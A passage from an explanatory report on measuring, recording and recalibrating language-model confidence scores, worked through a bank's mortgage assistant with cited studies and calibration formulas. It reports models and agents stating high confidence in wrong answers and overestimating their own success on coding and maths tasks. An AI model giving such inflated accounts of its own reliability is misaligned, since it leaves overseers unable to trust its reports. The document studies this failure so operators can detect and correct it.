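where the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Meyer and colleagues used three extra samples, so the score could only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. At the bank, three extra samples would mean 300,000 more calls a month.

The samples need some randomness, because at temperature 0 they would agree almost every time, whatever the quality of the answer. But operators cannot always set the temperature. OpenAI's guide says to remove the setting when a GPT-6 model uses reasoning, and Anthropic's interface returns an error for temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. The score then partly depends on a default that the supplier chose and could change. Anthropic's interface also returns only one answer per request, so each sample needs a separate request.

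Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a wrong answer can be stable. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. If the mortgage assistant has learned an outdated lending rule, it will probably apply that rule in every sample.

Results for this method need careful reading because researchers use the name "self-consistency" for different measures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a score of 0.999 for the "self-consistency" of ten samples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. In that paper, self-consistency is the number of the ten samples that were correct. Calculating it requires an answer key, which a bank doesn't have when a customer asks a new question.

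### Semantic entropy

Counting matches is easy when the answer is a name or a date. Two pieces of mortgage advice can mean the same thing with hardly a word in common. Semantic entropy, which Meyer and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, deals with this by sorting the samples into groups by meaning. A second model usually does the sorting, by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. The software then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

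$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of samples in group $g$. Suppose that the bank draws ten samples for one question. Seven recommend a fixed rate, two recommend a tracker and one tells the customer to speak to an adviser. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same samples give 1.16 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples meant the same thing, and 2.30 nats if all ten differed in meaning. Higher entropy therefore means less certainty, whereas a higher value of any other score here means more certainty.

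The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so a customer who received the tracker recommendation would have the same 0.80 in the record as one who received the fixed-rate recommendation, even though only two samples in ten supported the tracker. To capture that difference, the bank would also need to store the number of samples in the same group as the answer the customer received.

This is the most expensive of the methods. Drawing ten samples for every answer would take a million calls a month, not counting the calls for sorting. Sorting also adds errors. If a model grouped "you can afford this" with "you can afford this if your bonus continues", the assistant would look more certain than it was. The entropy is also 0 when all ten samples contain the same mistake.

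### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A linear probe turns one of these lists into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. Researchers find the weights from examples where they know whether the model was right.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built a probe that produces a confidence score from a model's activations. They asked open-weight models each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They also saved the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted weights to predict the share of correct answers from them. For a Qwen model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share, even though the prompt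 never mentioned confidence.

A probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's activations, which the bank does not have if the model runs on a supplier's servers. The bank would also need hundreds or thousands of labelled answers to fit the probe, and would have to refit it whenever the model changed. The probe's performance depends on which layer and token it reads. Cacioli tried six combinations on a small Gemma model, and the scores ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, where 0.5 is chance. The model's stated confidence scored 0.554 on the same scale.

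### A second model as judge

The operator can have a different model, called a judge, read the question and grade the answer. A judge is most useful when it is given evidence that the first model lacked or ignored. For the March complaint, the bank could give a judge the lending policy and the result of a fresh affordability check, and ask whether the advice complied. The result is a judged field, and producing it takes at least one extra model call, often a long one because the evidence has to go into the prompt. If the judge sees only the question and the answer and returns "85% likely to be correct", that score is another stated confidence, from a second model.

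Judge models make mistakes. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 short claims about 20 people, then gave Sonnet each claim with up to 30,000 characters of the person's Wikipedia article. Sonnet labelled 20 claims as contradicted by the article, but the researchers checked those 20 by hand and overturned 15. They did not describe a similar check of the claims Sonnet marked as supported, so they could have missed errors there too. A bank that uses a judge model should have people review a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

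### Where stated confidence comes from inside a model

With closed models, stated confidence is often the only kind available to the bank, so it matters how the number is produced. The model may work it out only when asked for it, or some kind of rating may already exist by the time the answer is finished.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments done at Google DeepMind, mainly on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. The researchers placed the request for a confidence rating after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break straight after the answer could not depend on the request. The researchers copied those activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The second question's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and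 answer stayed the same.

They then blocked connections inside the model. When they stopped the position that produces the number from drawing directly on the question and answer, about 10% of the outputs changed, no more than in a control test. When they blocked its connection to the line break instead, about 21% changed. The researchers conclude that the model mostly computes its rating while answering, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it on request. The rating also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on them explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

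A confidence rating made early is not necessarily a rating of correctness. Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to predict whether the model would be right and another to predict what confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the Qwen model, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. So although the model's activations contained useful information about whether it was right, the model seems to have used very little of that information to produce its stated confidence.

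When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the directions for accuracy and confidence were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and gave a rating in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. This seems to favor asking for the rating separately, but the evidence from larger models is mixed. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence given with the answer separated right from wrong answers slightly better than P(True) for DeepSeek and slightly worse for Sonnet.

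In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They took wrong answers that two small open-weight models had given with high confidence and replaced each with the correct answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Where the swap greatly reduced the model's preference for a high score, they traced which components were responsible. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model removed 74% to 79% of its preference for high scores over low ones. Mostly the same components mattered across different sets of questions, which suggests that the inflation comes more from the model than from the topic.

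*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of what the stored rating tracks. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a later step, it saw its answer again and chose either to send it to a user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how often a randomly chosen sent answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one, and compared this with how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

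When four models rated their confidence on a scale of labelled categories, the ratings predicted whether the model would send an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The gap was 5 to 26 percentage points across all eight combinations of model and question set, compared with a typical gap of about 2 points for token probabilities. Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability. The remainder still predicted whether the model would send the answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

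On this account, the 90% in the sample record mainly indicates that the assistant would have given its advice even if it had been allowed to decline. It also carries some information about correctness, because the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. The experiments on internal activations used open-weight models, mostly much smaller than the best commercial ones, and the bank cannot repeat them on a model it can access only through a supplier.

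### Recording the method with the number

| Method | Extra calls per answer | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities | Low score for a harmless choice of words |
| Stated confidence, with the answer | None | Text | High number for a wrong answer the model would stand by |
| Stated confidence or P(True), afterwards | 1 | Text; token probabilities for the measured version | Number shifts with the wording of the request |
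| Agreement | 3 or more | Text | Every sample repeats the same mistake |
| Semantic entropy | About 10, plus sorting | Text and a model to sort by meaning | Same as agreement; also wrong grouping |
| Probe | None | Activations and labelled answers | Stops working when the model changes |
| Second model as judge | 1 or more | Text, ideally with evidence | Judge's own errors |

The bank sends outputs that score below 0.70 to staff. The three tokens at the start of this section score 0.684 by the product of their probabilities, so they would go to staff, but 0.881 by the geometric mean, so they would go to the customer. Semantic entropy would be worse under the same rule because it rises when samples conflict, so staff would get the cases where the samples agreed and the conflicting ones would go to customers.

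Even a label such as "stated by model" is too broad, because the score can change with the wording of the prompt. Meyer and colleagues took 99 fixed answers from each model and asked for confidence again in two equivalent ways. One prompt asked for the probability of being correct, from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from one. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 compared with their original P(True) scores. At the bank's volume, a similar rate would move 4,000 to 9,000 cases a month across the threshold without any change in the advice.

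The sample record covers this with its method field and elicitation prompt version. For agreement, the details to log are the number of samples, their temperature and the matching rule. For entropy, it is the base of the logarithm, and for a judge, the model version and prompt. The bank can store these details once under a method version and put only that version in each record.

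## How reliable a model's stated confidence is

Researchers have checked the stated confidence of dozens of models, mostly using questions with known answers. Its reliability ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. Much of this variation comes from differences in the tasks, models and measures.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose that the bank puts 1,000 hard mortgage questions to its assistant and has underwriters mark the answers. The assistant gives a confidence of 95% for 800 answers, of which 720 are right, and 70% for the other 200, of which 110 are right. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the bank's.)

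Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. In the example, 90% of the first group and 55% of the second are right, so

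$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times |0.95 - 0.90| + 0.2 \times |0.70 - 0.55| = 0.07$$

The assistant's confidence differs from its accuracy by 7 percentage points on average. This figure, the expected calibration error (ECE), doesn't indicate whether confidence is too high or too low, so an analyst should also compare average confidence with overall accuracy. Here, average confidence is 90% and accuracy is 83%, so the assistant is overconfident.

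The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 180 of the 200 less confident answers had been right, the assistant would have been 20 points too cautious on those answers and 5 points too confident on the other 800, and the ECE would have been 0.08. Putting all 1,000 answers in one bin would have given an ECE of 0, because average confidence and accuracy would both have been 90%.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

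$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For the 1,000 mortgage questions this gives

$$\frac{720(0.05)^2 + 80(0.95)^2 + 110(0.30)^2 + 90(0.70)^2}{1000} = 0.128$$

A perfect score is 0, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25. The 80 wrong answers with 95% confidence contribute more than half of the total, because squaring gives confident mistakes more weight. A model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

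AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. The example has 830 right and 170 wrong answers, which make 141,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 64,800 pairs, and the two are tied in 67,500, so

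$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{64{,}800 + 0.5 \times 67{,}500}{141{,}100} \approx 0.70$$

If the software subtracted 10 points from every confidence value, the ECE and Brier score would change but the AUROC would not, because the order of the answers would stay the same.

An assistant can be perfectly calibrated and still give an auditor no help in finding its wrong answers. Suppose it is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. Its ECE is 0, and its Brier score of 0.0475 is much better than the 0.128 in the example, but its AUROC is 0.5. At the bank's volume, it would give 5,000 wrong answers a month, and no threshold could separate them from the right ones because they would all have the same confidence.

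A model's average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. An assistant that is right 95% of the time can be at most 5 percentage points too confident on average, while one that is right 20% of the time can be up to 80 points too confident. Good calibration on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones.

### Short questions with known answers

Early research gave mixed results. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Kadavath and others (2022) found P(True) fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. According to Karmakar and Chatterjee's *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Tian and others (2023) found that models trained on people's ratings could state useful confidence levels, while Xiong and others (2023) found systematic overconfidence, especially on harder tasks. These models are now several generations old, so the studies' figures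 are a poor guide to an assistant running today. Newer studies have again found both useful confidence levels and overconfidence.

The most favourable recent result comes from the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. The confidence each model gave with its answer had an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 0.03 for DeepSeek Flash, and an AUROC of 0.937 and an ECE of 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 5.

The test had only 99 questions, however. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors determines a ninth of its AUROC, so if the model had been confident about one error it was unsure of, the score could have dropped by as much as 0.11. Both models were also right more than 90% of the time, which left little room for overconfidence.

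The result also depended on when the software asked the model for its confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek in a second call, as the bank does, its average confidence was 78%, 13 points below its accuracy. Confidence was more reliable for ranking answers than for estimating accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.920. A bank using the same model and threshold would therefore escalate more cases if it asked for confidence after the answer rather than with it.

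Harder questions produced a much wider spread. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Because the questions are private, the models probably had not seen them in training. A quarter of the questions were calculations, and a quarter were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter asked for a specific word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

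Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than random guessing would: Claude Opus 4.1 (0.191), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.213), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.251) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367). All five answered more than half of the questions correctly, compared with an expected quarter for random guessing, but they scored worse because they were too confident in their wrong answers.

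One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The best models did slightly better, but one volunteer cannot represent people in general.

On the unknowable questions, many models stated about 25% confidence and were right more often than that. The prompt had told them that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. An assistant that gave low confidence whenever it lacked the facts would be very useful to the bank, but the bank's prompt cannot include a similar reference point, because a customer's question about a mortgage has no list of options.

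Small models do much worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five open-weight models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions with up to ten options. The models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B was right about 16% of the time and stated 94% confidence on average. Confidence measured by token probability was also too high, but by much less. On four easier sets of questions, neither method was consistently better calibrated.

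In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found that Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated. It was also right on 87% of the questions for which it returned a usable answer, so its average confidence could not have been more than 13 points too high. On a harder set of 1,000 questions with images, where accuracy ranged from 27% to 64%, all eight models tested were overconfident. Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10 points too high, and the most overconfident model's was 60 points too high.

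### Judgements about rules and documents

An assistant giving mortgage advice usually has to apply lending rules to a customer's circumstances, which is more like grading an exam answer against a list of criteria than recalling one fact. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave about 22,700 student answers in science to seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. For each answer, the model judged whether the student had met a criterion and rated its confidence in that judgement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with token probability and with agreement among five samples.

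Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in all three collections of answers, for both small and large models. Its average ECE was 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. This is encouraging for operators whose suppliers provide only text.

Part of the advantage over agreement probably comes simply from giving lower scores. All five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases, so those judgements got a score of 100%, although the models were right only about three-quarters of the time. A method that nearly always returns 100% has an ECE close to the error rate. A method that returns somewhat lower numbers will have a lower ECE, even if those numbers don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

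The ratings were slightly informative, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.64 depending on the collection and the size of the models. For the larger models, token probability ranked the judgements better than the ratings did in two of the three collections, although it was worse calibrated. In the best runs that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report, a school that wanted at most 5% of its accepted automatic grades to be wrong could accept about 11% to 20% of all automatic grades, and teachers would have to check the rest.

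*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a test that is closer to a bank's work. Sánchez wrote fictional credit memos, company reports and investment mandates, and asked six models 41 questions about them, three times each. The models could search the files. Some questions required them to combine facts from several documents, just as the mortgage assistant combines a customer's income with the lending policy.

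When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were scored as right. The bank's 70% escalation threshold would not have flagged any of the 21 wrong answers.

Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. In the same setting, its answers with a confidence of 90% or more had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time, while those between 80% and 89% were right only 65% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, five of Fable 5's six answers below 60% were wrong. But nine of its 81 answers at 90% or more were also wrong, and an auditor who looked only at low-confidence answers would have missed them.

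When a judgement has very few clues, a model's stated confidence can be almost useless for predicting whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports how six models did at telling a teenager's writing from other people's. The correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

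GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 62% on this task, compared with 98.5% on the financial documents. Its confidence was lower on the apparently harder task, but within that task it could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. At the bank, average confidence might fall when customers start asking about an unfamiliar product, and that fall would be worth investigating. The confidence scores for individual answers could still be useless for choosing which of them to review.

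### Long tasks with many steps

An agent that works through many steps has more chances to fail, and a single confidence value has to cover all of them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this with 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before, during and after the attempt. The second agent could read the code but could not run the tests that determined success.

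| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the task | AUROC before | AUROC during | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.55 |

All three models were heavily overconfident after the task, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Gemini's estimates before the task averaged 99%, so success looked equally certain on almost every task.

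Surprisingly, the estimates ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, when the second agent could read the finished code. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. However, the pattern appeared in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws attention away from the task's difficulty. In one case, the estimate before the attempt was 45%, with a note that the agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the code, the second agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

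The mortgage assistant could have a similar problem, because the bank's confidence prompt shows the model its finished answer. A fluent explanation of why a tracker mortgage suits the customer might raise its confidence score whether or not the affordability check ran.

Estimates made during the task gave no better warning of failure. Claude's confidence fell as the work progressed in 97% of runs and GPT-5.2-Codex's in 71%, but it fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, below its true success rate of 27%.

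In another test, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new request lowered the estimates for good and bad code almost equally, so it made them less extreme without improving the ranking. Recalibrating the original estimates would have reduced the ECE further. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones, which would be an improvement, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

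The most extreme task involved unsolved mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick out 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). For each one, the model had to state its probability of success, which could not be below 50%. It then attempted the conjectures over about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 from the main analysis because another proof already existed or the problem statement was faulty.

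The model solved nine of the other 87 conjectures (10%), with proofs that the researchers checked by computer. Its average stated probability was 62%. The Brier score was 0.351, so the model would have done better by stating 50% every time. However, its stated probabilities were useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 conjectures with a probability of 75% or more included four of the nine successes, so a mathematician with time for only 17 attempts would have done much better with these than with a random 17.

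The model may have been more overconfident in this study than it would be on problems someone else chose. It picked conjectures to which it gave a high probability, and estimates selected for being high tend to include many that are too high. Nine successes are also too few to estimate the AUROC precisely.

### How the results fit together

The table below orders the studies by how often the models were right. For Kaddour and colleagues, it uses the estimates made after the task. The ECE values for Sánchez are calculated from four confidence bands in the simpler setting, which had no irrelevant documents.

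| Study | Models | Task | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 91–92% | 0.03–0.05 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents | 83–89% | 0.05–0.16 | Not given |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Seven open-weight models, 4–120 billion parameters | Grading science answers | 70–78% | 0.12–0.22 | 0.57–0.64 |
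| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 15 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Private multiple-choice questions | 55–83% | 0.07–0.34 | Not given |
| Choi and colleagues | Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 | Questions with images | 27–64% | 0.11 for the best | Not given |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming tasks | 22–35% | 0.37–0.66 | 0.51–0.58 |
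| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Five open-weight models, 3–8 billion parameters | Hard exam questions | 16–29% | 0.61–0.78 | Not given |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Unsolved conjectures | 10% | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Task difficulty explains most of the pattern in calibration. Accuracy in these studies ranges from 10% to 92%, while average stated confidence mostly lies between about 60% and 98%, where researchers report it or give enough data to calculate it. Confidence falls much less than accuracy on harder tasks, so the gap between them grows. The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore compatible. The same bank could find an ECE of 0.03 for questions about opening hours and 0.40 for questions about self-employed applicants with two mortgages, and an average over both would not show how well calibrated the model is on either type of question.

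Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was better for the conjectures than for the science grading, even though calibration was terrible for the conjectures and much better for the grading. Discrimination was best for single facts, perhaps because a model's internal signals differ more between a familiar name and an unfamiliar one than between a sound judgement and a plausible but mistaken one. The studies can't show whether this is the reason, because the models, task length and difficulty all changed together.

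Larger models usually did better within a study. In the grading test, average ECE fell from 0.197 for small models to 0.142 for large ones, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models did better than smaller ones in every model family. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on their test than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. If the bank's supplier replaced the model with a cheaper one from a newer generation, the bank would have to measure calibration again.

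The wording of the request matters less than difficulty, but enough to affect individual cases. In the trivia study, 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold after a rewording. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared asking for a decimal between 0 and 1 with asking for a percentage. Average overconfidence changed by less than 10 points in four of their five models. In the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 60 points to 32, although the 32 comes from a single version of the exam prompt.

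The newest models in these studies are from the GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 generation. None of the studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Newer models will probably look better calibrated on old question sets because they answer more questions correctly. A supplier's claim of improved calibration is therefore informative only if the test was still hard for the new model.

### Answers with no readable confidence

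All these measures need a confidence value for each answer, and sometimes the software cannot find one. With one version of the task prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee's software could read a confidence value for only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's answers about the sentiment of short texts. With three other versions, it could read one for 94% to 99% of answers.

The confidence request was identical in all four cases. Changing only the wording of the original task changed the form of the model's reply to that request. An engineer at the bank who edited the main system prompt could therefore break the confidence field without touching the confidence prompt. The software accepted only a single well-formed number and limited replies to eight tokens, so it may have cut off some longer replies that would have contained one. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the share of readable replies from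 0.2% to 32%, which was still too low to use.

An average over all prompts would have hidden the near-total failure with one prompt. It would have shown that the software could read about 60% to 70% of Mistral's replies, which looks like a moderate fault across all prompts. The bank should count unreadable replies separately for each prompt version and model.

Researchers treat these gaps differently, which affects the results. Karmakar and Chatterjee exclude unreadable replies, as well as any combination of model, task and prompt for which fewer than 80% of replies are readable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead replace an unreadable reply or a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because a model that refuses the difficult questions would otherwise look better calibrated than it is. Most refusals in their test concerned words from books, where some models declined to reproduce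 copyrighted text.

Suppose the model in the worked example had replied "it depends on the lender" instead of giving a number for the 200 less confident answers. If the bank left those replies out, accuracy would rise from 83% to 90% and the ECE would fall from 0.07 to 0.05. The assistant would seem to have improved only because the calculation excluded a fifth of its answers and more than half of its mistakes.

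Problems with stated confidence can also affect some customers more than others. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared seven models on exam questions in English and in African languages. In the African languages, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561, worse than the 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two methods were about equal. Asking for stated confidence also produced more unreadable answers. In the African languages, the models were less accurate with the confidence request than without it when unreadable answers were counted as wrong, but slightly more accurate when only readable answers were compared. A bank that serves customers in several languages should therefore report the calibration error and the share of unreadable replies for each language.

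### Right answers marked as wrong

When a grader marks a confident, correct answer as wrong, the model looks overconfident. Test results therefore depend on the accuracy of the grading as well as on the model.

Meyer and colleagues first marked the models' trivia answers by automatic comparison with an answer key. The software treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and the key had the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. When the researchers checked every answer marked as wrong, they corrected four for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. After they made these corrections and dropped one question whose answer was in dispute, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%, and calibration looked substantially better. They did not re-check the answers marked as right, so the true accuracy may be lower.

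A badly designed marking rule can make a model seem far more overconfident than it is. In a test by Karmakar and Chatterjee, five models answered 80% of a set of science questions correctly when the prompt asked for just a letter. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, measured accuracy dropped to 14%. The marking software looked for the letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, but the models had put it inside a sentence. A better search of the same replies raised measured accuracy to 76%. Under the original search, a model that stated 80% confidence would have seemed 66 points overconfident. The researchers could find the error only because they had kept the full text of every reply.

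The financial test had a milder version of the problem. The marking software rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Sánchez originally found that 72% of wrong answers in the harder setting had a confidence of 80% or more. After a provisional re-marking, this fell to about 50%.

The bank would have the same difficulty with its own reviews, because underwriters can disagree about whether advice was suitable. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and exactly 950 are right. If underwriters mistakenly reject 4% of the right answers, measured accuracy is 91.2%, and a perfectly calibrated assistant looks almost 4 points overconfident. Having a second underwriter review a random sample would show how often this happens, provided they see neither the confidence score nor the first verdict.

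## Correcting confidence scores with logged outcomes and training

An operator can improve a model's confidence scores by adjusting them after the model states them, using logged answers that someone has since marked right or wrong, or by training the model to state better scores. Adjustment needs only the log and a short calculation, while training needs access to the model's weights or a supplier that offers the right kind of training.

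### Fitting a correction to reviewed answers

The sample record contains a confidence value from March and an underwriter's verdict from July. If the two are stored in different systems, an analyst can join them on the response identifier. The analyst then collects many such pairs, keeps those with the same returned model, system prompt and elicitation prompt, and records each verdict as 1 for suitable or 0 for unsuitable.

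In the bank's invented test of 1,000 questions, the assistant was right on 90% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence and 55% of those it gave with 70% confidence. The simplest correction, binning, replaces each confidence score with the share of right answers in its bin, so 95% becomes 90% and 70% becomes 55%. On the same 1,000 answers, this lowers the ECE from 0.07 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.128 to about 0.122.

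The ECE of 0 doesn't show how well the correction will work on new answers, because the analyst measured it on the same answers used to fit the correction. The 55% is based on 200 answers, so it has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. With ten answers, the margin would be about 30. The analyst should fit the correction on some of the reviewed answers and test it on the rest.

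Binning also has nothing to say about 90%, the value in the sample record, because no answer in the test had that confidence. Platt scaling fills such gaps with a smooth curve:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logit maps the scale from 0 to 1 onto all real numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result back. The analyst chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the outcomes. For the bank's test, $a \approx 0.95$ and $b \approx -0.61$ reproduce the 90% and the 55%, and they lower the sample record's score from 90% to about 82%. That is still above the 70% escalation threshold, so the customer would have received the same bad advice.

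Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets $b$ to 0 and $a$ to $1/T$, where $T$ is unrelated to the temperature used to sample the model's tokens. Shen (2026) points out in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that temperature scaling can never move a score from above 50% to below it. Shen tested a small Gemma model that answered about a quarter of a set of school science questions correctly but stated very high confidence. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.030.

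Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. The software merges neighbouring confidence levels that break this rule. If 100 answers at 80% confidence were right 76% of the time and 100 at 85% were right 72% of the time, both levels would become 74%. The method can fit any rising curve, but merging loses distinctions between levels. Across Shen's 11 small models and two question sets, merging reduced an average of 20 confidence levels to about five. Isotonic regression is also risky with very little data. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten answers per bin for binning but sets no minimum for isotonic regression.

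Zhao and colleagues compared all four methods on stated confidence, fitting each to half of the answers and measuring ECE on the other half:

| Correction | Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions (PopQA) | Qwen2.5-3B, factual questions (NQOpen) | Llama-3.2-3B, exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.555 | 0.176 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
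| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
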